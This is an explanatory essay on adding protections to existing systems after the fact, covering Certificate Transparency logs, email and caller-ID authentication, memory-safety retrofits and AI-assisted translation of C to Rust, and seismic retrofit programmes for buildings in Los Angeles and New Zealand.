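Google made Chrome require receipts for all certificates issued after April 2018. Apple did the same that October, and Mozilla followed for desktop Firefox in 2025. Google's rule exempted older certificates, but no certificate could then last much more than three years, so every exempt one had expired by mid-2021.

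### The hash tree

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a record of misdeeds is worthless if the wrongdoer can edit it. Certificate Transparency addresses this with a hash tree. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, here 32 bytes long. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

In a log of eight certificates, for example, the operator hashes each certificate to get h1 to h8, then hashes these values in pairs, so that h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together. Hashing the results in pairs gives h1234 and h5678, and hashing those two gives a single root. The operator signs and publishes the root. Altering or deleting any certificate would change every hash above it, including the root.

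To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies only h4, h12 and h5678. The checker computes h3 from the certificate, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log. The proof has one hash for each level of the tree, so for n certificates

size of proof = 32 bytes × log₂ n, with the logarithm rounded up

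For a log of a billion certificates, log₂ n is 29.9, so a proof needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The hashes of all billion certificates would total 32 gigabytes. Doubling the log adds only 32 bytes to the proof. Let's Encrypt now issues ten million certificates on many days, and a log of ten years of certificates at that rate would need a proof of 36 hashes.

A similar proof shows that today's tree contains yesterday's as its first part, with nothing altered or removed. Anyone who keeps old signed roots can demand this proof. It also exposes an operator who shows one version of the log to the public and another to a victim, provided that the victim and a member of the public compare the roots they received.

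Browsers mostly skip these proofs when they connect and rely on the receipts instead, because asking a log about a certificate would tell the log's operator which site the user is visiting. An attacker who controlled an authority and two logs could therefore get valid receipts for a certificate and keep it out of public view, at least until somebody audited the receipts, but gaining that control would be much harder than breaking into DigiNotar was.

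### What the logs catch and what gets past them

In 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Employees of Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had made it during a test. Symantec at first reported 23 such test certificates, but Google soon found more in the logs, and Symantec's count eventually passed 2,000. More failures came to light in 2017, and by late 2018 Chrome no longer accepted certificates from Symantec's old system. The logs gave Google evidence that Symantec couldn't dispute, and Google could act on it because it made Chrome.

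The logs do not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, which works until somebody notices it and browser makers block it. They also can't help site owners who never check them. And they don't show whether a site is honest, since a fraudster who registers a misspelt version of a bank's name can get a valid certificate for it.

A case from October 2026 shows that much still depends on what happens after detection. eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had generated eight of its signing keys with too little randomness, which let anyone forge certificates for any website, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). Markovic (2026) reported in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* that an attacker could recover the keys in under a second. To fool a browser that requires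 receipts, a forger would have had to publish the forged certificate in the logs. Most other software doesn't require receipts, so a forger could have attacked it without leaving a trace in the logs.

Mozilla learned of the problem at 20:06 on a Saturday and had blocked the eight certificates in Firefox by 22:59, without users having to update or restart anything, according to Jackson, in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Google blocked them in Chrome the same day, Apple two days later and Microsoft a day after that. Other software had to wait for updates. Jackson (2026), in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, listed a dozen programming tools and packages that needed their own fix. The fix for Node.js, which runs many web servers, was still pending three days after the first report. Browser makers can protect their own users within hours, but they have no control over software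 that connects to the web without a browser.

### Refusal as a mechanism

HTTPS and certificate logging spread once a gatekeeper could refuse anyone who lacked them. A site without HTTPS now loses visitors at Chrome's prompt, and an authority that doesn't log its certificates can't sell them. This largely removes the incentive problem that holds back source filtering, because the party that has to do the work also suffers if it doesn't. But the gatekeeper must be able to tell who lacks the protection and turn them away without losing too many of its own users. Email and telephony are useful tests of this approach because the original design of both lets senders lie about who they are.

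The email protocol lets a sender put any address in the "From" line. Engineers added three checks over the years. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message, and the receiver looks up the domain's public key to verify the signature. DMARC requires at least one of these checks to pass for the domain in the "From" line, and lets the owner state what receivers should do with mail that fails. All three existed by 2012, but many senders didn't use them.

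In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require all three from anyone sending more than about 5,000 messages a day to their users, and to delay or reject mail from those who didn't comply. Google later reported that unauthenticated mail to Gmail had fallen by 65%. Large senders need to reach Gmail's users, and the receiving server can check immediately whether a message passes.

The rule reached many domains, but the protection it requires is weak. It accepts a DMARC policy of "none", under which a domain's owner asks receivers to take no action against forgeries, so a company can comply and still be easy to impersonate. Google and Yahoo presumably chose this because a stricter rule would have blocked a lot of genuine mail, such as messages that mailing lists alter and forward.

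In telephony, the gatekeeper can't tell who is at fault. Caller ID displays whatever number the calling side supplies, so fraudsters can pose as banks and tax offices. Under a scheme called STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company signs the call with a statement of how sure it is that the caller may use that number, and the recipient's company checks the signature. US regulators required large carriers to adopt the scheme by mid-2021 in the parts of their networks that run on internet technology.

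Many calls still pass through older switches, and the signalling between those switches can't carry a signature. A call that starts out signed can therefore arrive unsigned because of a third company's old equipment. The receiving company can't distinguish it from a fraudster's call, and it can't refuse all unsigned calls without also blocking honest callers whose signatures were lost on the way. In 2025 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to require a workaround for the old networks, such as sending the signature separately over the internet. Until such a workaround is in place, the mandate has the same weakness as BGPsec. A careless company can also sign fraudsters' calls, so a signature doesn't prove that a caller is honest.

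### The power this gives to a few companies

A mechanism that depends on refusal gives a lot of power to whoever can refuse. On December 3, 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from March 15, 2027 Chrome would stop accepting authorities that sign with P-256, a very common type of key. Visitors to affected sites will see a full-page warning. Hurst estimates from the public logs that about 23% of unexpired certificates depend on such a key. So a single company gave the authorities behind those certificates 102 days' notice. US agencies had just warned of new findings that weaken some cryptography in use, but nobody has said publicly what the findings are, so outsiders can't judge whether the deadline makes sense.

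The deadline is feasible because certificates expire so quickly. Hurst expects nearly all the affected ones to expire before March anyway, and their replacements can come from other keys. Certificate lifetimes are still getting shorter. *Let's Encrypt Cuts Default Certificate Validity to 64 Days* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Let's Encrypt will cut its default lifetime to 64 days in February 2027 and to 45 days in 2028. At 45 days, a site has to replace its certificate at least eight times a year.

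Hurst notes that Google's certificate authority, which he founded, has the most certificates to move, with 15.2 of the 23 percentage points. Google evidently didn't write this rule to favour itself, which is mildly reassuring about this decision but doesn't make the company answerable for later ones.

Refusal can also harm people who did nothing wrong. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public record of that case, links to complaints about two Indian government websites that would not load. In 2011 Dutch government sites relied on DigiNotar, and Microsoft delayed its block in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request. The delay was meant to keep public services running, but it left Dutch users exposed. Microsoft and the Dutch government made that decision between themselves, and whether it was right is debatable.

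Governments have reason to want more say in these decisions, but giving it to them has its own dangers. In 2019 Kazakhstan's government told citizens to install a certificate that let it read their encrypted traffic, and Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the certificate in their browsers. In 2024 the European Union passed a law that requires browsers to recognise certificates from authorities approved by its member states. Hundreds of security researchers had objected to an earlier draft because it could have stopped browser makers from removing an authority that misbehaved. The final text leaves browser makers some room to act.

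The objection is a strong argument for oversight of browser makers, with published reasons, reasonable notice and a way to appeal, but a weaker one against gatekeeping altogether. Somebody has to decide which certificate authorities a browser accepts. Before the logs existed, the same few companies made that decision with much less evidence, and nobody outside could check it.

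## Memory safety, which needs information that C programs do not keep

Memory safety is harder to add late than a certificate requirement because the information needed to check it is usually missing. A browser can reject a site without a certificate because the connection shows whether there is one. A program is memory-safe if it only reads and writes data it currently holds, and stays within that data's bounds. Programs in C, the language of most operating systems, don't record those bounds, and its descendant C++ has much the same problem. *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* (Watson et al., 2025) attributes about two-thirds of critical vulnerabilities in every major system to memory errors. That has been true for more than twenty years, despite heavy spending on finding bugs.

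### What a C pointer leaves out

A C program finds its data through pointers, and a pointer is only a memory address, such as 5,000. The running program does not record how many bytes the data at 5,000 occupies or whether that data still exists. The programmer has to keep track of both, and the processor carries out almost any read or write that the program requests.

Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in the OpenSSL library that many websites used for TLS, shows what an out-of-bounds read can do. To check that a connection was alive, a browser could send the server a short text with its stated length and ask for the text back. OpenSSL never checked the stated length against the text's actual length. Someone who sent one byte but claimed to have sent 64,000 got back that byte and nearly 64,000 more from adjacent server memory, which sometimes included passwords or private keys.

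The other common error is use after release. When a program has finished with some data, it releases the memory and the system reuses the space. Suppose a program stores a customer's record at address 5,000 and releases that memory when the account closes, but another part of the program still holds the address. The system then stores an incoming message at 5,000. When that part of the program looks up the customer's permissions, it reads bytes that the message's sender chose.

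Stray writes are more dangerous still. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, gives the example of a login program that sets aside eight bytes for the password a user types, next to a flag that records success. A ninth character overwrites the flag, and any value other than zero counts as success, so any nine characters will open the door. (The correct password has eight characters, and C puts a zero byte at the end of every text, so even the correct password writes one byte too far.)

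### Making errors harder to exploit

The most widespread retrofits leave the error in place and obstruct what attackers usually do with it. In the classic attack, an overlong input overflows the memory reserved for it and replaces the return address, which determines where the program continues when the current function ends. The attacker points it at code hidden in the same input. A canary is a random number that the compiler places in front of the return address, and the program stops if the number has changed. With non-executable memory, the processor will not run anything stored in memory meant for data. Attackers responded by stringing together fragments of the program's own code, so operating systems began to load programs at random addresses, which makes the fragments harder to find. Control-flow integrity goes further by restricting each computed jump to destinations the compiler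 worked out in advance.

Canaries, non-executable memory and address randomisation are now on nearly every phone and computer because they add little overhead and require few changes to old code. A function with a canary can call one without, and most old programs run unchanged when their data is non-executable. Control-flow integrity spread more slowly. Its first implementation, at Microsoft in 2005, slowed programs by 16% on average.

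None of these four defences would necessarily stop the nine-character login. The extra character needn't reach the canary, it isn't code, the attacker doesn't have to know any address, and the program then takes a branch that its author wrote. Compilers that add canaries usually also move such flags out of the overflow's reach, but C fixes the order of fields within a record, so the same mistake inside a record remains exploitable. Canaries and random addresses must also stay secret, and an out-of-bounds read like Heartbleed's can reveal both before the attacker tries to write anything.

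### Putting the missing information back

SoftBound, a research compiler from 2009, records the start and end of the data behind each pointer in a separate table and checks every access against it. These checks stop both Heartbleed and the nine-character login, but not the use of memory after it has been released. An extension stops that too, but makes programs take more than twice as long to run.

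AddressSanitizer, which Google released in 2011, records which bytes of memory are valid rather than which bytes each pointer may reach. It leaves forbidden gaps around each piece of data and delays the reuse of released memory. It does not detect a read that jumps over a gap into other valid data. Developers mostly use it in testing, since few users would accept a program that runs far slower and needs three times the memory.

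Fil-C, a more recent compiler by Filip Pizlo, attaches bounds to every pointer to catch out-of-bounds accesses and uses automatic memory management to catch uses of freed memory. It works on ordinary C with few changes to the source.

All three tools have trouble with programs and libraries that are available only in compiled form. An old library passes a pointer as a bare address. The new code can either reject the pointer, which breaks the program, or accept it without a check. SoftBound works around this with hand-written wrappers for common libraries. Fil-C requires the user to recompile everything the program calls, which is impossible when a supplier has gone out of business or won't release the source.

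Some C++ data structures already store their own length, so checking that an access is within bounds takes very little time. In 2024 Google reported that it had turned on bounds checks in the standard C++ library across hundreds of millions of lines of code. The checks slowed its services by 0.3% on average and exposed more than 1,000 bugs. They can't help with plain pointers, which don't store a length.

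### Tags and bounds in hardware

With memory tagging, the processor does the check. The system gives each small block of memory one of 16 tags and puts the same tag into pointers to that block. If a program uses a pointer to access memory with a different tag, the processor stops the program. The tag fits into unused bits of the pointer, so pointers stay the same size and much existing software works once the system's memory allocator assigns tags.

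With only sixteen possible tags, a stray pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of matching if tags are random. An attacker whose target server restarts after each crash could try ten times and succeed with a probability of 1 − (15/16)^10, or about 48%, though the crashes might alert the owner. In 2024 researchers also showed how to learn the tags on a Google phone through side effects of the processor's predictions about which instruction comes next.

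Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, which arrived with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, addresses both weaknesses. It keeps different types of data apart, always gives neighbouring blocks different tags and hides the tags from that kind of attack. Apple turned it on by default for the core of the operating system and more than 70 other system processes. Apple could do this because, unusually, it makes the chip, the allocator and the operating system.

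CHERI, a design from Cambridge and SRI International, replaces the bare address with a pointer twice as long that contains its own bounds. The processor marks genuine pointers with a hidden bit. If a program tampers with a pointer, the bit is cleared and the program can't use that pointer. The protection doesn't depend on chance or secrets. In 2021 CHERI's developers adapted about 6 million lines of desktop software and had to change only 0.026% of them. But the longer pointers change the layout of data, and everything has to be recompiled for a new kind of processor.

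The slowdowns below are mostly averages from each tool's developers, on different programs, and are only roughly comparable.

| Retrofit | Slowdown | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries, non-executable memory, random addresses | A few per cent at most on modern machines | Attacks that change only data or first read the secrets |
| Control-flow integrity | 16% at first, later usually below 10% | Attacks that change only data |
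| SoftBound | 67% | Use after release |
| AddressSanitizer | 73% | Reads and writes that jump over a gap |
| Fil-C | Up to about fourfold | Errors in code outside its reach |
| Hardened C++ library | 0.3% | Plain pointers, use after release |
| Memory tagging | A few per cent, more if checks are immediate | About 1 in 16 random mismatches |
| CHERI | Around 15% on a prototype chip | Use after release, unless software also cancels old pointers |

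Hardware reduces the overhead of checking, but people get it only when they replace their machines. Wallach, who runs memory safety research at DARPA, the US military's research agency, asks what to do about "all the legacy computers in the world", which tagging and CHERI cannot protect.

### Writing only the new code in a safe language

The alternative to these retrofits is to leave the old code alone and write new code in a language that keeps the missing information. Java and Python have done this for decades, but they are somewhat slower than C and give programmers less control over the hardware. Rust gives programmers nearly as much control as C. It keeps track of each array's length and gives each piece of data one owner. The compiler tracks which parts of the program may use the data and rejects a program in which a reference might outlive the data, so most of the checking happens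 before the program runs. For jobs such as communicating with hardware, programmers can mark a block of code "unsafe" and are then responsible for checking it themselves.

Google has published the best evidence on how well this works. Memory errors accounted for 76% of vulnerabilities in its Android operating system in 2019 and 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the share did not fall only because other vulnerabilities increased. Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old C and C++ code.

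Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines and its Rust code about 0.2. The Rust figure rests on a single vulnerability in some 5 million lines, and most of the Rust is new, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if it contained 50 more, the density would be about 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the figure for C and C++. About 4% of the Rust, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines had as many vulnerabilities per line as the C and C++, they would contain about 200.

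The single vulnerability was in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images, where unsafe code could write past the end of its allocated memory. Google found the flaw before release. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks with pages that the program cannot access, which would have made the flaw harmless. The allocator is a retrofit of the older kind, so the two approaches work well together.

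Safer code also took less work to maintain. Google's developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and spent 25% less time reviewing Rust. The comparison used changes of similar size from overlapping groups of programmers, but Google didn't assign the language at random. If Rust did cause the difference, the company that does the work of adopting it also benefits.

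### Why old code gets safer

Code that stays in use has fewer vulnerabilities each year because people find and fix its bugs. This helps explain why Android improved so quickly while most of its code was still old. The turnover formula left this out by assuming that an old unit stays as dangerous as it ever was. Google estimated in 2024 that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. It calculated both figures from the average lifetimes of vulnerabilities, using data from Android and Chrome for the higher figure and from a separate academic study for the lower one.

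A half-life of 2.5 years fits that range, since it gives a fourfold decline in five years. After t years,

errors left = errors at the start × (1/2)^(t / 2.5)

Suppose developers have added the same amount of C to a program every year for 20 years, introducing 100 memory errors a year, and about 360 errors remain. They could rewrite all the code older than five years in Rust, but that three-quarters of the program contains only about 90 of the errors, and the total will climb again if they keep writing C. If they instead leave the old code in C and write only new code in Rust, the total falls to about 180 in two and a half years, 90 in five and 22 in ten. In five years, the second plan removes about three times as many errors as the first would remove at once, without rewriting any working code.

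The example assumes that somebody is looking for the errors, so code in an abandoned device won't improve in the same way. An attacker may need only one of the last 22 errors, so the fall in their number overstates the gain against a determined opponent. It makes sense to rewrite some old code first, especially the parsers that read files and messages from strangers, which Wallach says are arguably the source of 80% of reported vulnerabilities in C and C++. A parser in a safe language can still misread its input, and memory safety doesn't prevent attacks that pass data off as instructions, which are also a serious problem for AI agents.

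AI has also made the half-life less dependable, because that figure measured how fast people found bugs with older tools. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026), the AI company that makes the Claude models, had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities of all kinds to 680 open-source projects. It knew of patches for 629 of these vulnerabilities, or about 12%. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, the company describes volunteer maintainers as a major bottleneck. Where maintainers can keep up, old code should now improve much faster. Elsewhere, attackers with similar tools can find errors that would once have stayed hidden for decades, so leaving old code alone has become riskier.

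### Machine translation from C to Rust

Rewriting old code used to be too expensive to consider. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. In June 2025 DARPA started work with six teams on TRACTOR, a programme to translate C into safe Rust automatically.

To produce safe Rust, a translator has to recover the information that C leaves out. Older tools that follow fixed rules instead turn each C pointer into a raw pointer in unsafe Rust, which keeps the original errors. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes how Intel's tool recovers the missing information. In one example, a C record contains a pointer to data of an unspecified type, and only a function elsewhere in the program shows that the data is a hash table (a structure for quick lookups). The tool searches the program for such uses and gives the most informative ones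 to a language model. With that context, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol inferred the type correctly in all ten attempts. The tool also has the Rust compiler reject any unsafe code, so the model must produce code that the compiler can check for memory safety.

The tool successfully translated 75 of 80 small test projects, using expert-written tests to correct errors along the way. In a larger trial, it turned about 112,000 lines of libgit2, a library for tracking changes to files, into safe Rust that compiled. It translated the code in about 4,600 pieces for roughly $2,500, an average of 55 cents a piece or 2 cents a line. But some commands crashed immediately because the model had compared addresses instead of contents and had left several functions as empty stubs. A developer with an AI assistant got the tested commands working in eight hours, with $6.50 in model costs.

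The libgit2 trial deliberately used no tests, but even good tests miss many errors. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translated six programs of 6,000 to 23,000 lines for between $460 and $1,780 each. The system strips a program down to a minimal version, translates that, and restores one feature at a time. All six translations passed every test the system was given, but only 62–92% of the tests it was not given. Most also ran 1.28 to 1.51 times slower than the original. The researchers had put 20 historical vulnerabilities back into one interpreter, and the translation eliminated the memory errors among them.

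Two rewrites of working software show how much it helps to have something to check the new code against. For the Ladybird browser, a developer used AI to move 25,000 lines from C++ to Rust in two weeks. Willison (2026) quotes the developer's account, in which the two versions gave identical output throughout, thanks in part to an excellent public set of tests for JavaScript. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language with much of C's freedom. Its creator thought a hand rewrite would take a small team a year, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. AI agents produced a million lines for the Rust version in under two weeks. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and that he used Anthropic's model. A count in the forum thread *AI and Rust triggers* found 10,428 unsafe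 blocks in the new code, each a place where the compiler's guarantee depends on the author being right.

So the cost of writing the replacement has fallen sharply, and faster than the cost of showing that it does the same job. AI can also help with the second task. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 of the small projects, at a median cost of $4.20, and these tests guided translation as effectively as the experts' tests had. However, none of those projects had more than 3,500 lines. Old code without a specification is a harder problem, because other software may depend on its mistakes.

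### Proving old code safe

A mathematical proof can show that old code is safe without changing it, provided that the code has no errors. For each memory access, the proof has to establish how long the data is and whether it still exists. Because the proof supplies this missing information, the program needs no extra checks and runs at full speed. Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs for 123 open-source libraries from a joint project with the company Theorem.

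Claude started from fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and check for crashes. It turned each test into a statement about every possible input and then proved it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these programs and show that each exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. When a proof failed because the code was wrong, Claude fixed the bug before proving the statement.

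The guarantee covers only the test program, so the proof leaves out any library function that the program never calls. The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that they don't cover programs that do several things at once, libraries that load while a program runs, or faulty hardware. Most people run these libraries on other processors and load them at run time, so the copies on their machines don't yet have a proof.

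Other groups have started to close that gap. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete program for x86, the processor family in most PCs. The work is harder on x86, where one routine for comparing two texts takes 316 instructions in the usual library, against 14 in the RISC-V version. The proof assumes a particular processor model and a program that contains its own copy of the library. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, went beyond memory safety and proved that the unmodified machine code of the messaging app Signal's main library has key security properties, such as keeping past messages secret if a key leaks.

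Their 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and state what the code should do. People have to trust those lines, and a computer checks the rest. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this description is now the bottleneck, because a proof holds only for the model and the statement it was given. For example, a library proved never to crash can still return the wrong answer. But for memory safety the statement is short and nearly the same for every program, which makes memory safety one of the best properties to prove late.

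### A standard for memory safety

Although many techniques are available, a hospital buying a scanner has no simple way to require memory safety. Watson and colleagues want a standard that defines memory safety without naming a product. A buyer could then ask for "strong" memory safety, which prevents a broad set of errors with certainty, and a supplier could provide it with Rust, CHERI or proofs. Canaries and random tags would count as weaker protection. Suppliers pay for memory safety, but customers and the public bear most of the cost when it is missing, and they can't tell which products have it.

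One of their sample rules would require strong memory safety in all networking equipment shipped after 2034. Such a rule gives manufacturers time, but it exempts a router sold in 2033, which may still be running in 2050. In their tentative timetable, nearly all new security-critical systems are memory-safe by 2037 and ordinary new systems about a decade later, with some unsafe old devices remaining even then. They published it before AI translation and proof required little effort, so it may now be too pessimistic for software that somebody still maintains. It could easily be right about devices whose makers no longer issue updates, since nobody could install even a perfect translation on them.

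## Building codes and the hazards that only rebuilding removes

Building codes have long made exemptions like the one for old routers, but for things that last much longer. A code sets minimum standards for structure, fire safety and access, and it binds people who put up new buildings. It usually grandfathers the buildings that already stand, because their owners followed the rules of the day and no city can afford to rebuild itself whenever engineers learn something. (Lawmakers have written similar exemptions for AI systems already on the market.)

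Owners replace only about 1% of buildings a year, so the exempt ones last a very long time. Los Angeles requires owners to strengthen certain wooden apartment blocks that predate 1978. If the city had relied on replacement at that rate instead, about 62% of the buildings from 1978 would remain in 2026, and 29% in 2100.

New buildings can also add to the problem. In the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. hits $1-billion earthquake milestone* (2022), the seismologist Lucy Jones complains that California's minimum standards still allow buildings that a major earthquake would damage beyond repair. The engineer Keith Porter estimates that a stronger standard would add 1–2% to construction costs. In 2018 the governor vetoed a bill to set up a committee on the question. Any tougher code will probably exempt buildings built in the meantime.

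Most codes can require safety upgrades to an existing building when its owner plans a major renovation or a change of use. That timing makes sense because the owner has already hired builders and may have emptied the rooms. In New Zealand, someone who converted an earthquake-prone office block into flats typically had to bring it to at least 67% of the standard for a new building.

Triggers can also discourage the work that lawmakers want. New Zealand counted earthquake strengthening as an alteration, so an owner who applied to reinforce a wall also had to improve fire escapes and disabled access as far as was reasonably practicable. The extra cost led some owners to put off strengthening. The Los Angeles ordinance of 2015, reproduced in *Project Establishment and Funding Request* (Fierce, 2024), avoids this problem for wooden buildings by letting owners leave old wiring, plumbing and fire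 systems as they are unless these endanger life.

### How deep a protection sits

The cost of adding a protection to a building depends mainly on how much of the building workers have to open up and whether people can stay during the work. A smoke alarm needs a few screws and a battery, while sprinklers need pipes, a water supply and a day or so of work in each flat. In 2011, contractors fitted sprinklers throughout Callow Mount, a 13-storey block in Sheffield, in under four weeks and for about £1,150 a flat, with the tenants still living there.

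Strengthening a frame costs more because builders have to reach the parts that hold the building up, although in some buildings they are easy to reach. A second staircase is much harder to add because it needs space on every floor, openings through every slab and a route from every front door. An external staircase avoids cutting the slabs, but residents still have to reach it without passing through somebody else's flat. In most finished towers, that means giving up homes or rebuilding the core.

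### Strengthening a weak ground storey

Many older apartment blocks in Los Angeles have flats above an open parking level, with thin posts in place of a front wall. About 200 buildings with this weak ground storey collapsed in the 1994 Northridge earthquake, and 16 people died in one of them.

An earthquake moves the ground sideways, and the building's mass resists the movement. Each storey has to carry the sideways force from everything above it. In a three-storey block, suppose the roof and the two upper floors each contribute 100 units of force. The top storey then carries 100 units, the middle one 200 and the ground storey 300. Roughly,

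sideways movement of a storey = force it carries ÷ its stiffness

If all three storeys were equally stiff, the ground storey would move three times as far as the top one. If parking has replaced most of its walls and left it a fifth as stiff, it moves 15 times as far as the top one and accounts for more than four-fifths of the building's movement. The weight above is then off-centre and pushes the posts further over. The building may also twist, because the parking level usually has a solid wall at the back and none at the front.

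The Los Angeles ordinance offers a simple test for this. A ground-floor wall line is "soft" if it has less than 70% of the stiffness of the wall above, and "weak" if it has less than 80% of that wall's strength. (Stiffness determines how far a wall moves under a given force, and strength determines how much force it takes before it fails.)

To fix the problem, an engineer first calculates how much force the ground storey must carry and how much its existing walls can take. Builders then pour a new concrete footing beside the parking bays and put up a steel frame on it. The footing holds the frame down when sideways force pulls up on one end. The frame has rigid corners, which resist leaning but leave room for cars. Builders connect the floor above to the frame so that the frame takes the force instead of the posts. Where the ground floor has wooden walls, they can nail on plywood and anchor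 the walls to the foundation.

The new frame also shouldn't be too strong, because a very strong ground storey passes more of the shaking up to the flats, whose walls nobody has reinforced.

Most of this work takes place in the car park, so tenants can usually stay. City officials put the typical cost at $80,000 to $160,000 per building.

The ordinance also covers older concrete buildings, where the weakness is inside the columns. Concrete resists crushing but cracks when pulled or bent, so builders put steel bars in it. Modern columns also have closely spaced steel hoops around the bars, but in many older columns the hoops are too far apart. When an earthquake bends such a column back and forth, concrete breaks away between the hoops, the bars buckle, and the column may drop the floor it supports. Two concrete buildings accounted for 133 of the 185 deaths in the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch,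 New Zealand. Engineers can wrap the columns in steel or carbon fibre, or add new concrete walls from the foundations to the roof. Either way, builders may have to work on every floor, in rooms that people use.

### Results in Los Angeles

According to *Soft Story Retrofit Program*, published by the city's building department (LADBS), the city began sending orders to owners of weak-storey buildings in May 2016, starting with the largest blocks, and started sending the last batch in November 2017. The figures below come from two other LADBS publications, *Soft Story Retrofit Program Status as of February 1, 2024* (2024) and *Non-Ductile Concrete Retrofit Program Status as of February 1st, 2024* (2024).

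| | Weak ground storey | Brittle concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings covered | 12,347 | 1,194 |
| Time allowed after the order | 7 years | 25 years |
| Owners who had met the requirement to submit plans | 95% | 12% |
| Buildings that had met the final requirement | 9,377 (76%) | 72 (6%) |

The weak-storey building owners with the latest deadlines still had at least nine months to finish, so 76% was a good result. The concrete programme allows much more time, but it was already behind. Owners had three years to return a checklist describing their building, and 38% had not done so.

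The city has also struggled with its own 14 concrete buildings, which include the Griffith Observatory. When its engineering bureau looked for consultants to fill in the checklists in 2019, none responded. The last checklist was due in November 2021, but Fierce reports that the bureau's staff completed the set only by 2023. The bureau then budgeted up to $200,000 per building for feasibility studies and drawings alone, which is more than a typical weak-storey retrofit costs. The work is due by 2042 or 2043, depending on the building.

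Owners pay for the work but can pass part of the cost on to tenants. Porter estimated that the first 8,100 weak-storey retrofits cost $1.3 billion and strengthened 117,000 homes, or about $11,000 a home. Los Angeles caps the resulting rent increase at $38 a month, according to *City of Palo Alto Seismic Hazard Identification and Risk Management Program* (Saiyed, 2025). At that rate, a landlord would need 24 years to recover the full cost.

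Few owners volunteer to pay this much, even with subsidies. Berkeley offered up to 40% of the cost of strengthening concrete buildings, and the owners of 11 of the 750 eligible buildings went ahead. Oakland offered 75% of the cost to the owners of 1,400 weak-storey buildings and received about 200 applications. Its grant could not cover them all, and the city funded 37. San Francisco made weak-storey retrofits compulsory for about 4,900 buildings, and Saiyed reports 94% compliance.

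A legal duty to retrofit works better when it affects an owner's other interests, such as selling or borrowing. Los Angeles records each order in the county's property records, where buyers and lenders can find it, and selling the building does not extend the deadline. Mandatory retrofits still take time. Culver City's *Seismic Retrofit Program* counted 58 finished retrofits in January 2026 among the 462 buildings whose owners the city had notified.

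### Benefit-cost ratios for new codes and retrofits

The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020) estimates that adopting the latest American building codes saves $11 for every dollar spent, while retrofitting private buildings saves $4. The new codes add only about 1% to construction costs compared with 1990 standards. By these estimates, building in safety seems nearly three times as good an investment as adding it later.

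For earthquakes alone, however, the ratio is 12 to 1 for new codes and 13 to 1 for retrofits. The lower overall figure for retrofits comes largely from wildfire. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2019) estimates that all worthwhile retrofits would cost $520 billion. Protecting homes near wildland accounts for $240 billion of that and would save $430 billion. Without those homes, the ratio for retrofits rises from about 4 to above 6.

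Retrofits also do well because the institute chose measures that were likely to pay off, such as strengthening weak ground storeys and securing water heaters. It left out old concrete and steel-framed buildings, and listed whether to ignore, fix or demolish them as an open question. The 13 to 1 ratio therefore applies to protections near the surface or in an accessible part of the frame, and is not evidence that deeper hazards are cheap to remove.

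Porter estimates that weak-storey retrofits in Los Angeles save even more, at $32 per dollar spent. He expects the first 8,100 retrofits to prevent 1,500 deaths, at a cost of under $900,000 per death prevented even if the property saved isn't counted. Los Angeles has unusually dangerous faults, so a high ratio is plausible. But Porter also led the institute's study, so the two estimates aren't independent.

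### New Zealand cuts back its retrofit duty

After the Christchurch earthquake, New Zealand adopted one of the world's strictest retrofit laws. From 2017, councils had to identify earthquake-prone buildings, and owners had to demolish them or strengthen them to at least 34% of the standard for a new building. Owners had 15 years in zones of high earthquake risk and up to 35 years elsewhere, but only half as long for priority buildings in medium- and high-risk zones.

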